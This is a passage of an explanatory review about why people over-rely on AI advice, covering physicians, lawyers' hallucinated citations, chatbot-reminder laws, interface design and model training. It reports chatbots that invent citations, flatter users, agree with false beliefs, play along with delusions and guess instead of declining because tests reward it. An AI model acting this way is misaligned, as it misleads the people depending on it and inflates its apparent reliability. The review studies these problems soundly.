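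She also needed to know how patients did without the drug, but only about three of those labelled highly sensitive went untreated. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered anyway, so someone who treated most of them would see a long series of apparent successes.

Vinas and colleagues expected the labels to have more influence on physicians who thought the AI system was reliable or had a positive attitude to AI. In the first experiment, which measured both, they found no significant evidence of this. If attitudes make little difference, persuading doctors to be more sceptical of AI in general may not change what they prescribe.

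The physicians may have had good reasons to follow the labels. They knew nothing else about the disease and had not been told whether the AI system had been validated. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that doctors learn to follow tested guidelines unless they have strong reasons not to, and that deference may have been appropriate here. Leaving a patient untreated to see what happens also puts the patient at risk. But these reasons explain the physicians' prescriptions better than their final ratings of the drug, which they could have based on the recoveries they had just seen.

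The experiments don't show that the physicians followed the labels because they came from AI, since nobody saw the same labels from a human expert. In an earlier experiment, Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern among members of the public without describing the labels as coming from AI. Physicians averaging more than ten years' experience made the same kind of mistake, although no experiment compared them directly with the public. Most chatbot users have an even harder task, because they rarely see the result of following one answer right away, let alone the results of 60 similar answers.

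### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts offer a test of penalties outside the laboratory. Paying people for accuracy in the chatbot experiments made them somewhat more careful, but they had little to lose. A lawyer who cites an invented case risks a fine, the loss of a client and possibly her licence. In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules also requires anyone who signs a filing to make a reasonable inquiry into its legal basis first. Checking whether a case exists usually takes a minute or two.

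The first widely publicised example was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed invented cases from ChatGPT. In June 2023, Judge Castel of the federal court in Manhattan fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He attached one of the invented cases to his opinion, marked with a warning not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the main American legal research databases, then added the full text of the fake case along with the opinion, with links to other fake cases. They removed the text within days, but until then a lawyer who searched for the case could have found it in the databases where lawyers are supposed to check that cases are real.

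In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) says he suspected in 2023 that publicity about invented citations would "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake, a view he now calls naive. Courts have kept finding invented citations. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was suspected but unconfirmed.

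The database grew from 149 cases on 9 June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a legal software vendor.

*A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) reports that invented citations are the most common problem. Courts also find false quotations and real cases that don't support the claim, and a lawyer who only confirms that a case exists will miss these errors. UNC Law Library cites research by Magesh and colleagues (2025) in which leading specialist AI tools for legal research hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Someone who pays for such a tool may reasonably expect it to be safer than ChatGPT, and may check it less.

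The growing count seems to show that penalties don't work, but it can't show this without a denominator. Let N be the number of filings that people prepare with AI, e the share that still contain a false citation when they reach the court, and s the share of those that lead to a decision in the database. Then

cases in the database = N × e × s

Penalties are meant to reduce the share of filings that contain a false citation, but the number of recorded cases can rise even when that share falls. Suppose that in one year people prepare 100,000 filings with AI, 1% contain a false citation, and 10% of those end up in the database, which gains 100 cases. The next year people prepare a million such filings, only 0.4% contain a false citation, and 15% of those end up in the database, which gains 600 cases. These figures are invented, and nobody has published the real ones.

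The number of filings prepared with AI has almost certainly risen since 2023. Courts may also have become better at detecting false citations. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains much of the growth in recorded cases, and asks why, if it does, people have not found more cases from 2023 and 2024. But judges and opposing lawyers check the filings in front of them and have little reason to reread those in closed cases. Better detection would therefore mostly add cases from recent filings to the database.

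Many false citations never enter Charlotin's database. UNC Law Library observes that a false citation is visible only if someone caught it and a court then reported it. Its figures for early June 2026 suggest that reporting is uneven. About 720 of the 1,058 American cases in the database came from federal courts and about 340 from state courts, although state courts handle the great majority of American lawsuits. State trial courts publish fewer of their decisions, which probably explains much of the difference. Counts of reported cases also vary by source. At about the same time, Lexis had marked 889 decisions as discussing suspected hallucinations and Westlaw had marked 797.

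A better test would be to compare random samples of filings from before and after a rule change. Florida is one place to do this, because its Supreme Court amended the state's court rules in late May 2026 to require verification that cited authorities exist and that the citations are accurate. If false citations became rarer in Florida than in similar states without such a rule, that would be good evidence that the requirement helped.

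Even without a denominator, the database shows that penalties have not eliminated the problem. One reason may be that a check is worthwhile when p × d × L > c, and a fine increases only L, the loss from an error that nobody catches. Suppose looking up a case takes four minutes (c) and always reveals a fake (d = 1). A lawyer who thinks that 1% of the citations are fake (p) should check if an uncaught fake would lose her more than 400 minutes of work. If she thinks the rate is one in 100,000, the loss would have to exceed 400,000 minutes, or more than three years of full-time work. Larger fines therefore do little to persuade someone who is almost certain that a citation is real. News of other lawyers' fines may do more by correcting her estimate of p. Making people more accountable also doesn't guarantee more care, as Mosier and colleagues found with pilots.

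In early June, according to UNC Law Library, about 60% of the people in the American cases were representing themselves and 40% were lawyers. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, connects this to the cost of legal representation, which leads people who can't afford a lawyer to depend on free or cheap AI tools. People representing themselves have no law licence to lose and may have no subscription to Westlaw or Lexis. Even when a case exists, they may be unable to tell whether it supports their argument.

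The split doesn't show that lawyers are more careful, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with AI. But in more than 400 of the 1,058 cases (40%), a false citation reached the court even though lawyers had the training, the duty and usually the means to check it.

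## Asking people not to treat chatbots as human

Reminding people that a chatbot is not a person means asking them to resist the tendency to see human qualities in things that aren't human, which psychologists have studied since the 1940s. Knowing about computers doesn't remove this tendency. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job included testing the company's language model LaMDA for discriminatory speech, became convinced that the model was sentient, even though he knew it was a program.

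### Why people see minds in machines

In 1944, Heider and Simmel showed people a short film of moving geometric shapes and asked them to write down what they saw. All but one described the shapes as if they were alive, for instance as fighting or trying to escape. Reinecke's *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist* gives an evolutionary explanation. On the savanna, mistaking a predator for the wind could be fatal, while the opposite mistake caused only a brief fright, so people who saw agents too readily would have survived more often. This is plausible but hard to test. It is also unclear how much the viewers believed their own descriptions, since "the triangle chased the circle" may just be the shortest way to describe the film.

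Reinecke argues that fluent language itself signals an agent. Babies who can't yet speak treat communication as a sign of agency, often a stronger one than physical resemblance to a person or animal. Until recently this inference was nearly always right, because anything that could hold a conversation was a person.

People can start treating a chatbot as human after very little conversation. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the program ELIZA at MIT in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what people typed and turning their own words into questions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. She may just have disliked having her employer read over her shoulder, but she was still typing something private to what she knew was a program.

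Modern chatbots offer many more cues. A review, *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, cites research in which emotional tone, references to a personal past and phrases such as "I might be wrong" made chatbots seem more conscious. The last cue is awkward for developers, who would also want a chatbot to admit uncertainty to discourage overreliance. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which people responded differently to the same cue, with some seeing the chatbot as more conscious and others as less.

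### What users believe about chatbots

The usual guidance does not distinguish between believing that a chatbot is human, believing that it has a mind, and responding to it socially without believing either. A "this is AI" notice contradicts only the belief that the chatbot is human.

Few people who open a chatbot app seem to believe they are talking to a human. Almost everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew they had talked to AI, even without a label. The mistake is easier to make when a company gives its customer service bot a name and a photograph, so customers need a notice there.

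Colombatto and Fleming (2024) found that 67% of 300 American adults surveyed attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. This figure includes people who attributed only a little, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of Americans think ChatGPT feels as they do. It may also be out of date, since people now use more capable chatbots.

People who used ChatGPT more were more likely to attribute consciousness to it, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI conscious most people say yes*. Use may create the impression of a mind, or people who already have that impression may enjoy using chatbots more. Reinecke mentions a survey that supports the first explanation. Seeing real ChatGPT transcripts made people attribute more human traits to the model, even though researchers had told them that a language model wrote the text.

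*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) distinguishes attributing experience to a chatbot, such as emotions and consciousness, from attributing intelligence to it, such as reasoning and planning. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of general-knowledge questions in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes in people's beliefs better than seeing it as conscious. Reminding users that a chatbot has no feelings may therefore do little to make them question its answers, and some may accept all its answers because they see it as an unfeeling calculator.

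Reinecke, by contrast, says that people are far more likely to trust an AI system that seems human, which makes its false statements harder to spot. Both claims could be true if a human-like style makes a chatbot seem more competent. In that case, telling users that the chatbot has no feelings would not change why they trust it. Dohnány and colleagues say there is little direct evidence that anthropomorphism makes people more likely to adopt a chatbot's beliefs.

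People can also treat a chatbot socially without believing anything false about it. A woman who thanks a chatbot for a recipe would probably say, if asked, that it can't appreciate her thanks. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a tension between users' knowledge that a chatbot is programmed and their habit of attributing intentions to it. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which people consistently ascribed beliefs and goals to systems they acknowledged had none, especially when the systems used language and responded to what people said. Some of this may be a figure of speech, as when someone says her printer hates her, so experiments that measure behaviour are more informative.

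### Whether people get used to it

The best-known of these experiments tested whether people are polite to computers. People tend to give kinder answers when an interviewer asks about herself than when somebody else asks about her. In 1994, Nass and colleagues looked for the same pattern with a desktop computer. The computer showed students 20 facts about American culture, gave them a test and praised its own teaching. The students then rated its performance, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room.

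Students who rated a computer on that same computer gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10, and those who rated it on a different one gave it 4.5. The researchers had avoided almost anything that could make the computer seem human. It had no voice or picture, and it called itself "this computer" rather than "I".

Nass and his colleague Byron Reeves concluded that such responses are automatic. They argued that human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially, so people respond socially to anything that gives similar signals, regardless of what they know about it or how much experience they have. If they were right, reminding people that a chatbot is a machine would do little to change how they respond to it.

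Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people at a Dutch university, using the original scripts. The average was 5.7 on both computers. The new experiment could have missed a small difference, but it would very probably have detected one as large as the original. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to new technology. The students in the 1994 experiment used computers every day for email and word processing, but they had never used one that taught and praised them.

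The result has other possible explanations. Heyselaar acknowledges that participants may have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite on both. Their average scores were indeed close to those of the polite group in 1994, although scores from different countries and decades are hard to compare. The original difference also came from only 20 students, so it may have been exaggerated. If so, people showed little of this politeness even in 1994.

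Heyselaar expects people to stop responding socially to chatbots and robots too. She cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and found it less likeable, less believable and less intimate with each conversation. But people's responses to a desktop computer that doesn't use the word "I" are a poor guide to how they will respond to a chatbot that remembers their birthday and asks about their job interview. Developers also keep adding new abilities, such as realistic voices, so the novelty may not wear off as it did with desktop computers.

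A falling average can also hide people who become more attached. Users who grow bored leave, and those who stay are likely to be the ones who still feel a connection. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. People with a stronger desire for social connection attributed more human qualities to the chatbot, and people who did so were more likely to report that it had affected their relationships with family and friends. Because the study could not randomly assign people to anthropomorphise the chatbot, some other trait may explain both the anthropomorphism and the reported effects. Still, the people who most want company may be the slowest to adapt, and they are the people lawmakers most want to protect.

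### What the reminder laws require

Several American states now require companies that offer companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user, to give users reminders. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, notes that California and Washington define these chatbots by what they can do, so their laws may also cover general-purpose assistants. The table shows the reminder rules as the states first enacted them.

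| State | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| New York, from November 2025 | At the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours if it continues | Same as adults |
| California, from January 2026 | Only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human | Told that it is AI, then reminded at least every three hours that it is not human and to take a break |
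| Washington, from January 2027 | At the start and at least every three hours | At the start and at least every hour |
| Oregon, from January 2027 | Only if a reasonable person would believe the chatbot was human | Told that it is AI, then reminded of this at least every three hours and urged to take a break |

California's rules for minors apply only if the company knows that a user is a minor. Oregon's also apply if the company has reason to believe so. Washington's apply if the company knows the user is a minor or if the chatbot is directed at minors.

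California and Oregon's test for adults concerns the belief that the chatbot is human, so a man who knows that his companion is software need never see a notice, however attached he is. An earlier version of California's bill, described in a State Assembly committee analysis, would have reminded every user at the start of each interaction and every three hours after that. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law doesn't explain how to apply the reasonable-person test, and Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) advises that companies may want to show the notice even if they think many users don't need it. Many adults who know they are talking to software may therefore see it anyway.

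New York's notice must state that the user "is not communicating with a human", according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1702. Notifications* (2025). A separate bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), would also have required companies to say that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", in bold capitals in written notices. Some accounts of the law quote this sentence as if it were in force, but it is not in the enacted section. It would have contradicted the belief that a chatbot has a mind, whereas the enacted notice contradicts only the belief that it is human. The enacted wording also avoids a philosophical dispute, because everyone can agree that a chatbot is not human, but experts disagree about what consciousness requires, even though most deny that today's systems are conscious.

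A reminder every three hours misses a good deal of heavy use. A teenager who talks to a companion for two and three-quarter hours every evening spends more than 80 hours a month with it but never reaches the three-hour mark. Gluck notes that California's law doesn't say how long a pause must be before the three-hour count restarts, so short breaks might postpone the reminder indefinitely.

Both California and New York have since added stronger rules for minors. On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed a law that replaces companies' existing duties towards minors. Companies will still have to give children periodic notices, and default settings will limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. A child on those settings could never reach the old three-hour reminder. In October,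 New York's governor signed a law against chatbots that lead minors to believe they are human, alive or able to feel human emotions, according to Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026). The New York law regulates the product rather than relying on children to remember that it is a chatbot.

### Whether reminders could do harm

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and communication, criticised repeated reminders that chatbots are not human in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. They based their argument on earlier research, not a new experiment.

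Critics' main objection to reminding users that a chatbot isn't human is that users already know. Studies of people in relationships with chatbots have repeatedly found that they know their companions aren't human and become strongly attached to them anyway. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius says it would be a mistake to expect mandatory reminders to greatly reduce the risks for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot to talk to.

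They also argue that reminders could strengthen attachment. People may confide in a chatbot because they expect it not to judge them, tease them or spread their secrets, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. Reminding a lonely student that the listener isn't human could therefore encourage her to tell it more. In *Ask the expert*, an interview with Higley (2026), Campos-Castillo adds that chatbot companies don't have the same legal duties of confidentiality as therapists, so the student would also be putting her privacy at risk.

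Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's gravest concern is that reminders could distress users. Someone who feels that a chatbot is her only support may feel even more alone when reminded that it isn't a person. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a participant who was sharing personal difficulties with an AI companion and felt "really sad" about venting to an AI because it seemed that there was nobody else. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that in extreme cases reminders might contribute to suicidal thoughts. They point to one young person's final message, which expressed a wish to join the chatbot. A single message can't show that a reminder would have made things worse, but it is a reason to test reminders carefully on people at risk.

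If reminders are useless because users already know that the chatbot is not human, it is unclear how the same reminders could make users confide more or feel lonelier. The most likely explanation is that a reminder brings a known fact to mind at a particular moment, much as a widower always knows that his wife has died but may feel it most when a letter arrives in her name. But bringing a fact to mind could also help. A user who remembers that her companion is software might call a friend or relative instead, if she has one.

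The closest experiment to a direct test of the point about confiding found the opposite of what they suggest. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues had 22 adults talk to two identical chatbots about topics such as work, health and social life. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as "Sam", a human research assistant. People wrote more to Sam and found the conversation more comforting, although most suspected that both were chatbots. The results were mixed, however, because people used more emotional language with D12 and rated it slightly friendlier.

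This study had 22 people and used mostly neutral questions, so it is weak evidence about someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. It also compared a chatbot introduced as a machine with one introduced as a person, whereas a reminder law changes how often people are told that a chatbot is a machine. Ibrahim and colleagues found no detectable effect from a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human", but that doesn't settle the matter either, because their participants had one short conversation and no existing bond with the chatbot. No published trial seems to have measured what repeated reminders do to attachment or distress among regular companion users.

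Such a trial would be fairly easy to run. A company could randomly vary when its users see the notice, within what the law allows, and measure how lonely they feel, how much they confide and how often they see other people. Comparing states would be cheaper but less reliable. New York has required companies to give adults repeated reminders since November 2025, and California has no such requirement for adults. But a company may show all its users the same notice for simplicity, and the states' other rules differ too.

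Reminders might do more for people who have lost track of what a chatbot is. Dohnány and colleagues, two of whom have treated patients with emerging psychosis or mania that chatbot use appeared to worsen, describe how a false belief could grow in conversation. If a man tells his companion chatbot that it must be lonely when he logs off, a chatbot that tends to agree and play along may say that it misses him. This strengthens his belief, and his next message then invites an even warmer reply.

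To test whether beliefs can escalate in this way, the researchers ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the chatbot and another played a user with some degree of paranoia. The two copies made each other more paranoid, though patients may respond differently from a simulated user. If the process works this way in people, a notice every three hours would have to counteract everything the chatbot had written in between. Washington's law takes account of this by requiring companies to take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human or contradicting the notice.

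### When human terms help

Some writers want people to stop using human terms for AI systems altogether. In *Stop Treating AI Models Like People*, Luccioni and Marcus call ascribing a mental life to chatbots "overattribution". The campaign group EPIC stresses in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* that language models string likely words together without understanding them.

But human terms are often the quickest way to predict what a chatbot will do, as *Three frameworks for AI mentality* argues. People can often guess how ChatGPT will respond to a request by imagining a helpful, honest assistant with beliefs and goals to match. Knowing that the system predicts likely text is far less useful. The woman who asks a chatbot about the quarrel with her sister can predict that it will probably take her side if she thinks of it as eager to please. Gina Neff's remark that AI systems make up answers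 to please people is useful in the same way.

Anthropic's 2026 writing on the "persona selection model" gives a reason why human terms work. In this account, a language model learns from its training text to imitate many characters, and further training mostly selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. If that is right, psychological terms can accurately describe how the assistant behaves, and users who avoid them lose useful information.

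Some philosophers would go further and say that these predictions succeed because chatbots have something like beliefs and desires. Jerry Fodor argued along these lines about people, but the inference is less secure for a system trained on human writing. Readers can predict what Sherlock Holmes would say about a muddy boot without concluding that he has beliefs, because Conan Doyle made him consistent.

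Even if users could predict perfectly what a chatbot will say, that wouldn't show that it was true. Most people sound less sure when they know less, so their confidence helps listeners judge what they say. A chatbot's confident tone is a much poorer guide, and Dohnány and colleagues point out that chatbots also give in too readily when users challenge them. Users who judge a chatbot as they would a person will therefore misread both its confidence and its concessions, however well they can predict its tone.

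Attachment also needs more than predictability. A friend can notice that someone hasn't been in touch, turn up at the door, or risk the friendship by saying something unwelcome. A user who dislikes what a chatbot says can tell it to behave differently or start a new conversation. The comfort people get from chatbots can still be real, and Dohnány and colleagues cite users who report being happier and even having fewer suicidal thoughts. But a chatbot can comfort someone without being able to do the other things they need from a friend.

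Describing a chatbot as playing a role may keep the benefits of human terms with less of the risk. When Dohnány and colleagues use the word "belief" for chatbots, they mean only that a chatbot can play an agent that has beliefs. Brogan, in *Altering our language can help us deal with the intelligence of chatbots*, reports a similar proposal from a researcher at Imperial College London, who suggested that changing how people talk about these systems could help people adapt. No one has tested whether a change of vocabulary would alter how people feel during a conversation with a chatbot.

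## Changing the interface and the model instead of the user

A company that anticipates users will accept its chatbot's wrong answers can change the product as well as ask users to be careful. It can redesign the interface so that users think about a question before they see the answer, or can check the answer more easily. It can also retrain the model to make fewer errors, express uncertainty and flatter users less. Users would still have some work to do, but catching errors would depend less on their remembering a warning at the right moment.

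### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt doctors before they settle on an obvious diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted the idea to AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

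Some participants saw the system's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others used one of three forcing designs. They answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. Another group had no AI system.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
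| Found the right ingredient when the AI system was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong suggestion | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but people still followed almost half of the wrong suggestions, and people without AI did much better on the same questions. Forcing made almost no difference to overall accuracy. If a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that people with a correct suggestion found the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw it immediately and 67% with forcing. That gap is a rough estimate and may be due to chance, but it suggests that forcing made people slightly less likely to use good advice.

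Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The evidence for this is mixed. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but they did not find the task harder, and the differences in trust and willingness to use the system could be due to chance. The conflict between approval and performance is clearer across individuals, since people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong.

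Forcing may also help people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helps others. When the system was wrong, forcing raised the share of that group who got both the ingredient and the replacement right from 2% to 11%. Among everyone else, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But the two groups had similar gains in finding just the ingredient (21 and 17 percentage points).

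*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing on longer documents. Its 214 participants reviewed five AI-written drafts, three of which contained planted errors, along with the system's plan for each. Some participants first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, some both kinds, and some neither.

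People who answered only the assumption questions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people who answered only the what-if questions accepted the most. The assumption group did significantly better than the what-if group, but not significantly better than people who answered no questions. Participants still considered the what-if questions more helpful, so companies that choose a design by asking users what helped them could choose the wrong one.

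The result is also uncertain because the raw figures conflict with an analysis that adjusts for differences between participants. In the adjusted analysis, the assumption group had lower odds of judging a draft correctly than the group with no questions, while the raw figures show the opposite. The adjusted analysis also reverses which drafts were harder to judge, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards.

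### When explanations and sources help

An explanation helps a user catch an error only if she can check the explanation. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people could compare it with the maze in front of them. But if a chatbot explains why a medicine is safe to take with grapefruit, it mostly makes further claims about the medicine, which may be no easier to check than the answer.

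Explanations of this second kind tend to persuade users. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including the wrong ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. This matters little if the explanation is a proof the user can follow, but more if she accepts the answer because the model seems to have weighed the evidence carefully.

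People relied less on wrong answers when they noticed inconsistencies in the explanation, according to *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. For example, a chatbot might tell a traveller that she doesn't need a visa and then advise her to apply for one a month before she leaves. A developer who trains a model to write smoother explanations, without making its answers more accurate, would remove a sign that an answer may be wrong. An interface could instead make inconsistencies easier to see, for instance by generating several answers to the same question and highlighting where they differ. Ibrahim and colleagues mention comparing samples of a model's output as one promising way to estimate its uncertainty.

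Links to sources seem to help more consistently. In the same research, clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on wrong ones. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) points out that participants in an earlier experiment with sources opened at least one only 22–28% of the time. The researchers in that experiment had also chosen accurate, high-quality sources. In everyday use, a link may lead to a page that doesn't support the answer, and a reader who never opens it won't find out.

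Warren and colleagues tried putting the evidence closer to the answer. Their 208 participants assessed an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, and could open the two documents each verdict was based on without leaving the page. They rated these documents as the most useful source of information, whether the verdict was right or wrong. In early test sessions without a time limit, people often read the documents so closely that they ignored the AI system, so the researchers had to redesign the task to make people consider its verdicts.

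People opened the documents less often when they also saw a written explanation. The more they trusted the system, the more they relied on its explanations rather than the documents. The people most likely to accept a wrong verdict may therefore be the least likely to see the evidence against it. Participants were also paid to evaluate the system, so they probably read more than someone who wants a quick answer.

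Many chatbot answers mention evidence without linking to it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. The chatbot's answer used words that invoked research, reports, experts or another authority in 31.9% of these exchanges, but included a web address in only 1.33%. The first figure may be nearer 21%, because a small manual check found that about a third of the matches were false. The second is probably too low, because the saved conversations sometimes omit links that users saw. Even so, an answer that mentions "studies" without naming any may sound well supported even though it gives the reader no source to check.

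General information about a system has a different effect from evidence about one answer. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 149 people and showed some of them a summary of the values that an AI writing assistant supposedly held. On average, this reduced the share of their essays that came from the assistant by 20%. But most of the assistant's suggestions were neutral towards those values, so the summary seems to have made people warier of all its suggestions. That may be good for a personal essay, where using one's own words matters, but it would not help someone tell a right answer from a wrong one.

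### The trial of cues for physicians

The strongest evidence for case-specific cues comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) that follows up their earlier trial of flawed advice. In the new trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

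One randomly chosen group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw two cues, ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of the particular recommendation. The rating averaged the confidence of three language models and was shown as a percentage and a traffic light.

The trial plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered lists these models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so ChatGPT's own model helped rate its advice. Under the plan, the light was red if the average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

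Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the answers. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or about as large as the 14-point gap between good and flawed advice in the earlier trial. That average covers all six cases, only three of which had flawed advice. The cues raised scores on those three by about 15 points if they had no effect when the advice was correct, and by more if they made physicians doubt some correct advice.

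The researchers tested both cues together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. The accuracy rate was the same for every case, so only the traffic light could help a physician decide which recommendation to doubt. The light is therefore the more likely source of the benefit. A larger trial could give some physicians only the accuracy rate and others only the light.

Much of the help came from the system. The physicians still had to act on a red or orange light, but three models had already helped detect the possible error. The trial is therefore good evidence that a product can direct people's attention, but weaker evidence that people can compensate for errors by themselves.

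The errors in the trial may also have been unusually easy for the models to detect, because the researchers had planted them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, the cause of the mistake may also lead it to rate the answer with high confidence. The other two models may share the mistake, for example if all three were trained on text that recommended an outdated treatment. The light could then turn green for a wrong recommendation and lead the physician to skip a check she would otherwise have made. Requiring 100% confidence should make false green lights rare, but physicians may trust the light more because it is rarely wrong.

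### Stating doubt and declining to answer

A model can also express doubt in the answer itself. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a simulated AI search engine. When the search engine's answers began with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Phrases without "I", such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect, so developers can't easily avoid first-person wording, even though it can also make a chatbot seem conscious.

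When a model is very likely to be wrong, declining to answer may be better. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that current training discourages this. The problem begins when a model first learns from a large body of text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no learnable pattern and may appear in the text only once. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues predict that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

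Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while a model that declines has no chance. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to prefer models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose to change the scoring. A test would state a confidence threshold t, give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

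p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is greater than zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

Results that OpenAI published alongside the paper show that accuracy scores can hide large differences in how often models give wrong answers. On the factual test SimpleQA, its model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model scored slightly higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

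A model could help users considerably by declining to answer questions it would get wrong. If the AI model in the film quiz by Marcoccia and colleagues had done this, people might have used their own memory or admitted that they didn't know. But a model that declines too often also withholds right answers, which has the same result as underreliance and gives the user no chance to accept them.

Users may also not accept a refusal. Biswas and Lin found that in conversations where people were seeking information, a refusal was associated with nearly three times the usual odds that the user would challenge the chatbot instead of accepting its reply. Some of these refusals probably had reasons other than uncertainty, such as a request that broke the company's rules. But if a model gives in when users insist, it may still end up guessing after it first refuses.

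### Warmth and flattery

Making a chatbot friendlier can make it less accurate. In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five language models to give warmer, more empathetic replies and compared the retrained models with the originals. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks that included medical questions, factual questions and conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the user expressed sadness.

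Retraining alone doesn't seem to explain the errors, because models retrained to be colder stayed about as accurate as before. The warmer models did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer that relied on those tests could miss the problem. But the researchers used their own training method, and a company that trained a model for warmth and accuracy together might lose less accuracy.

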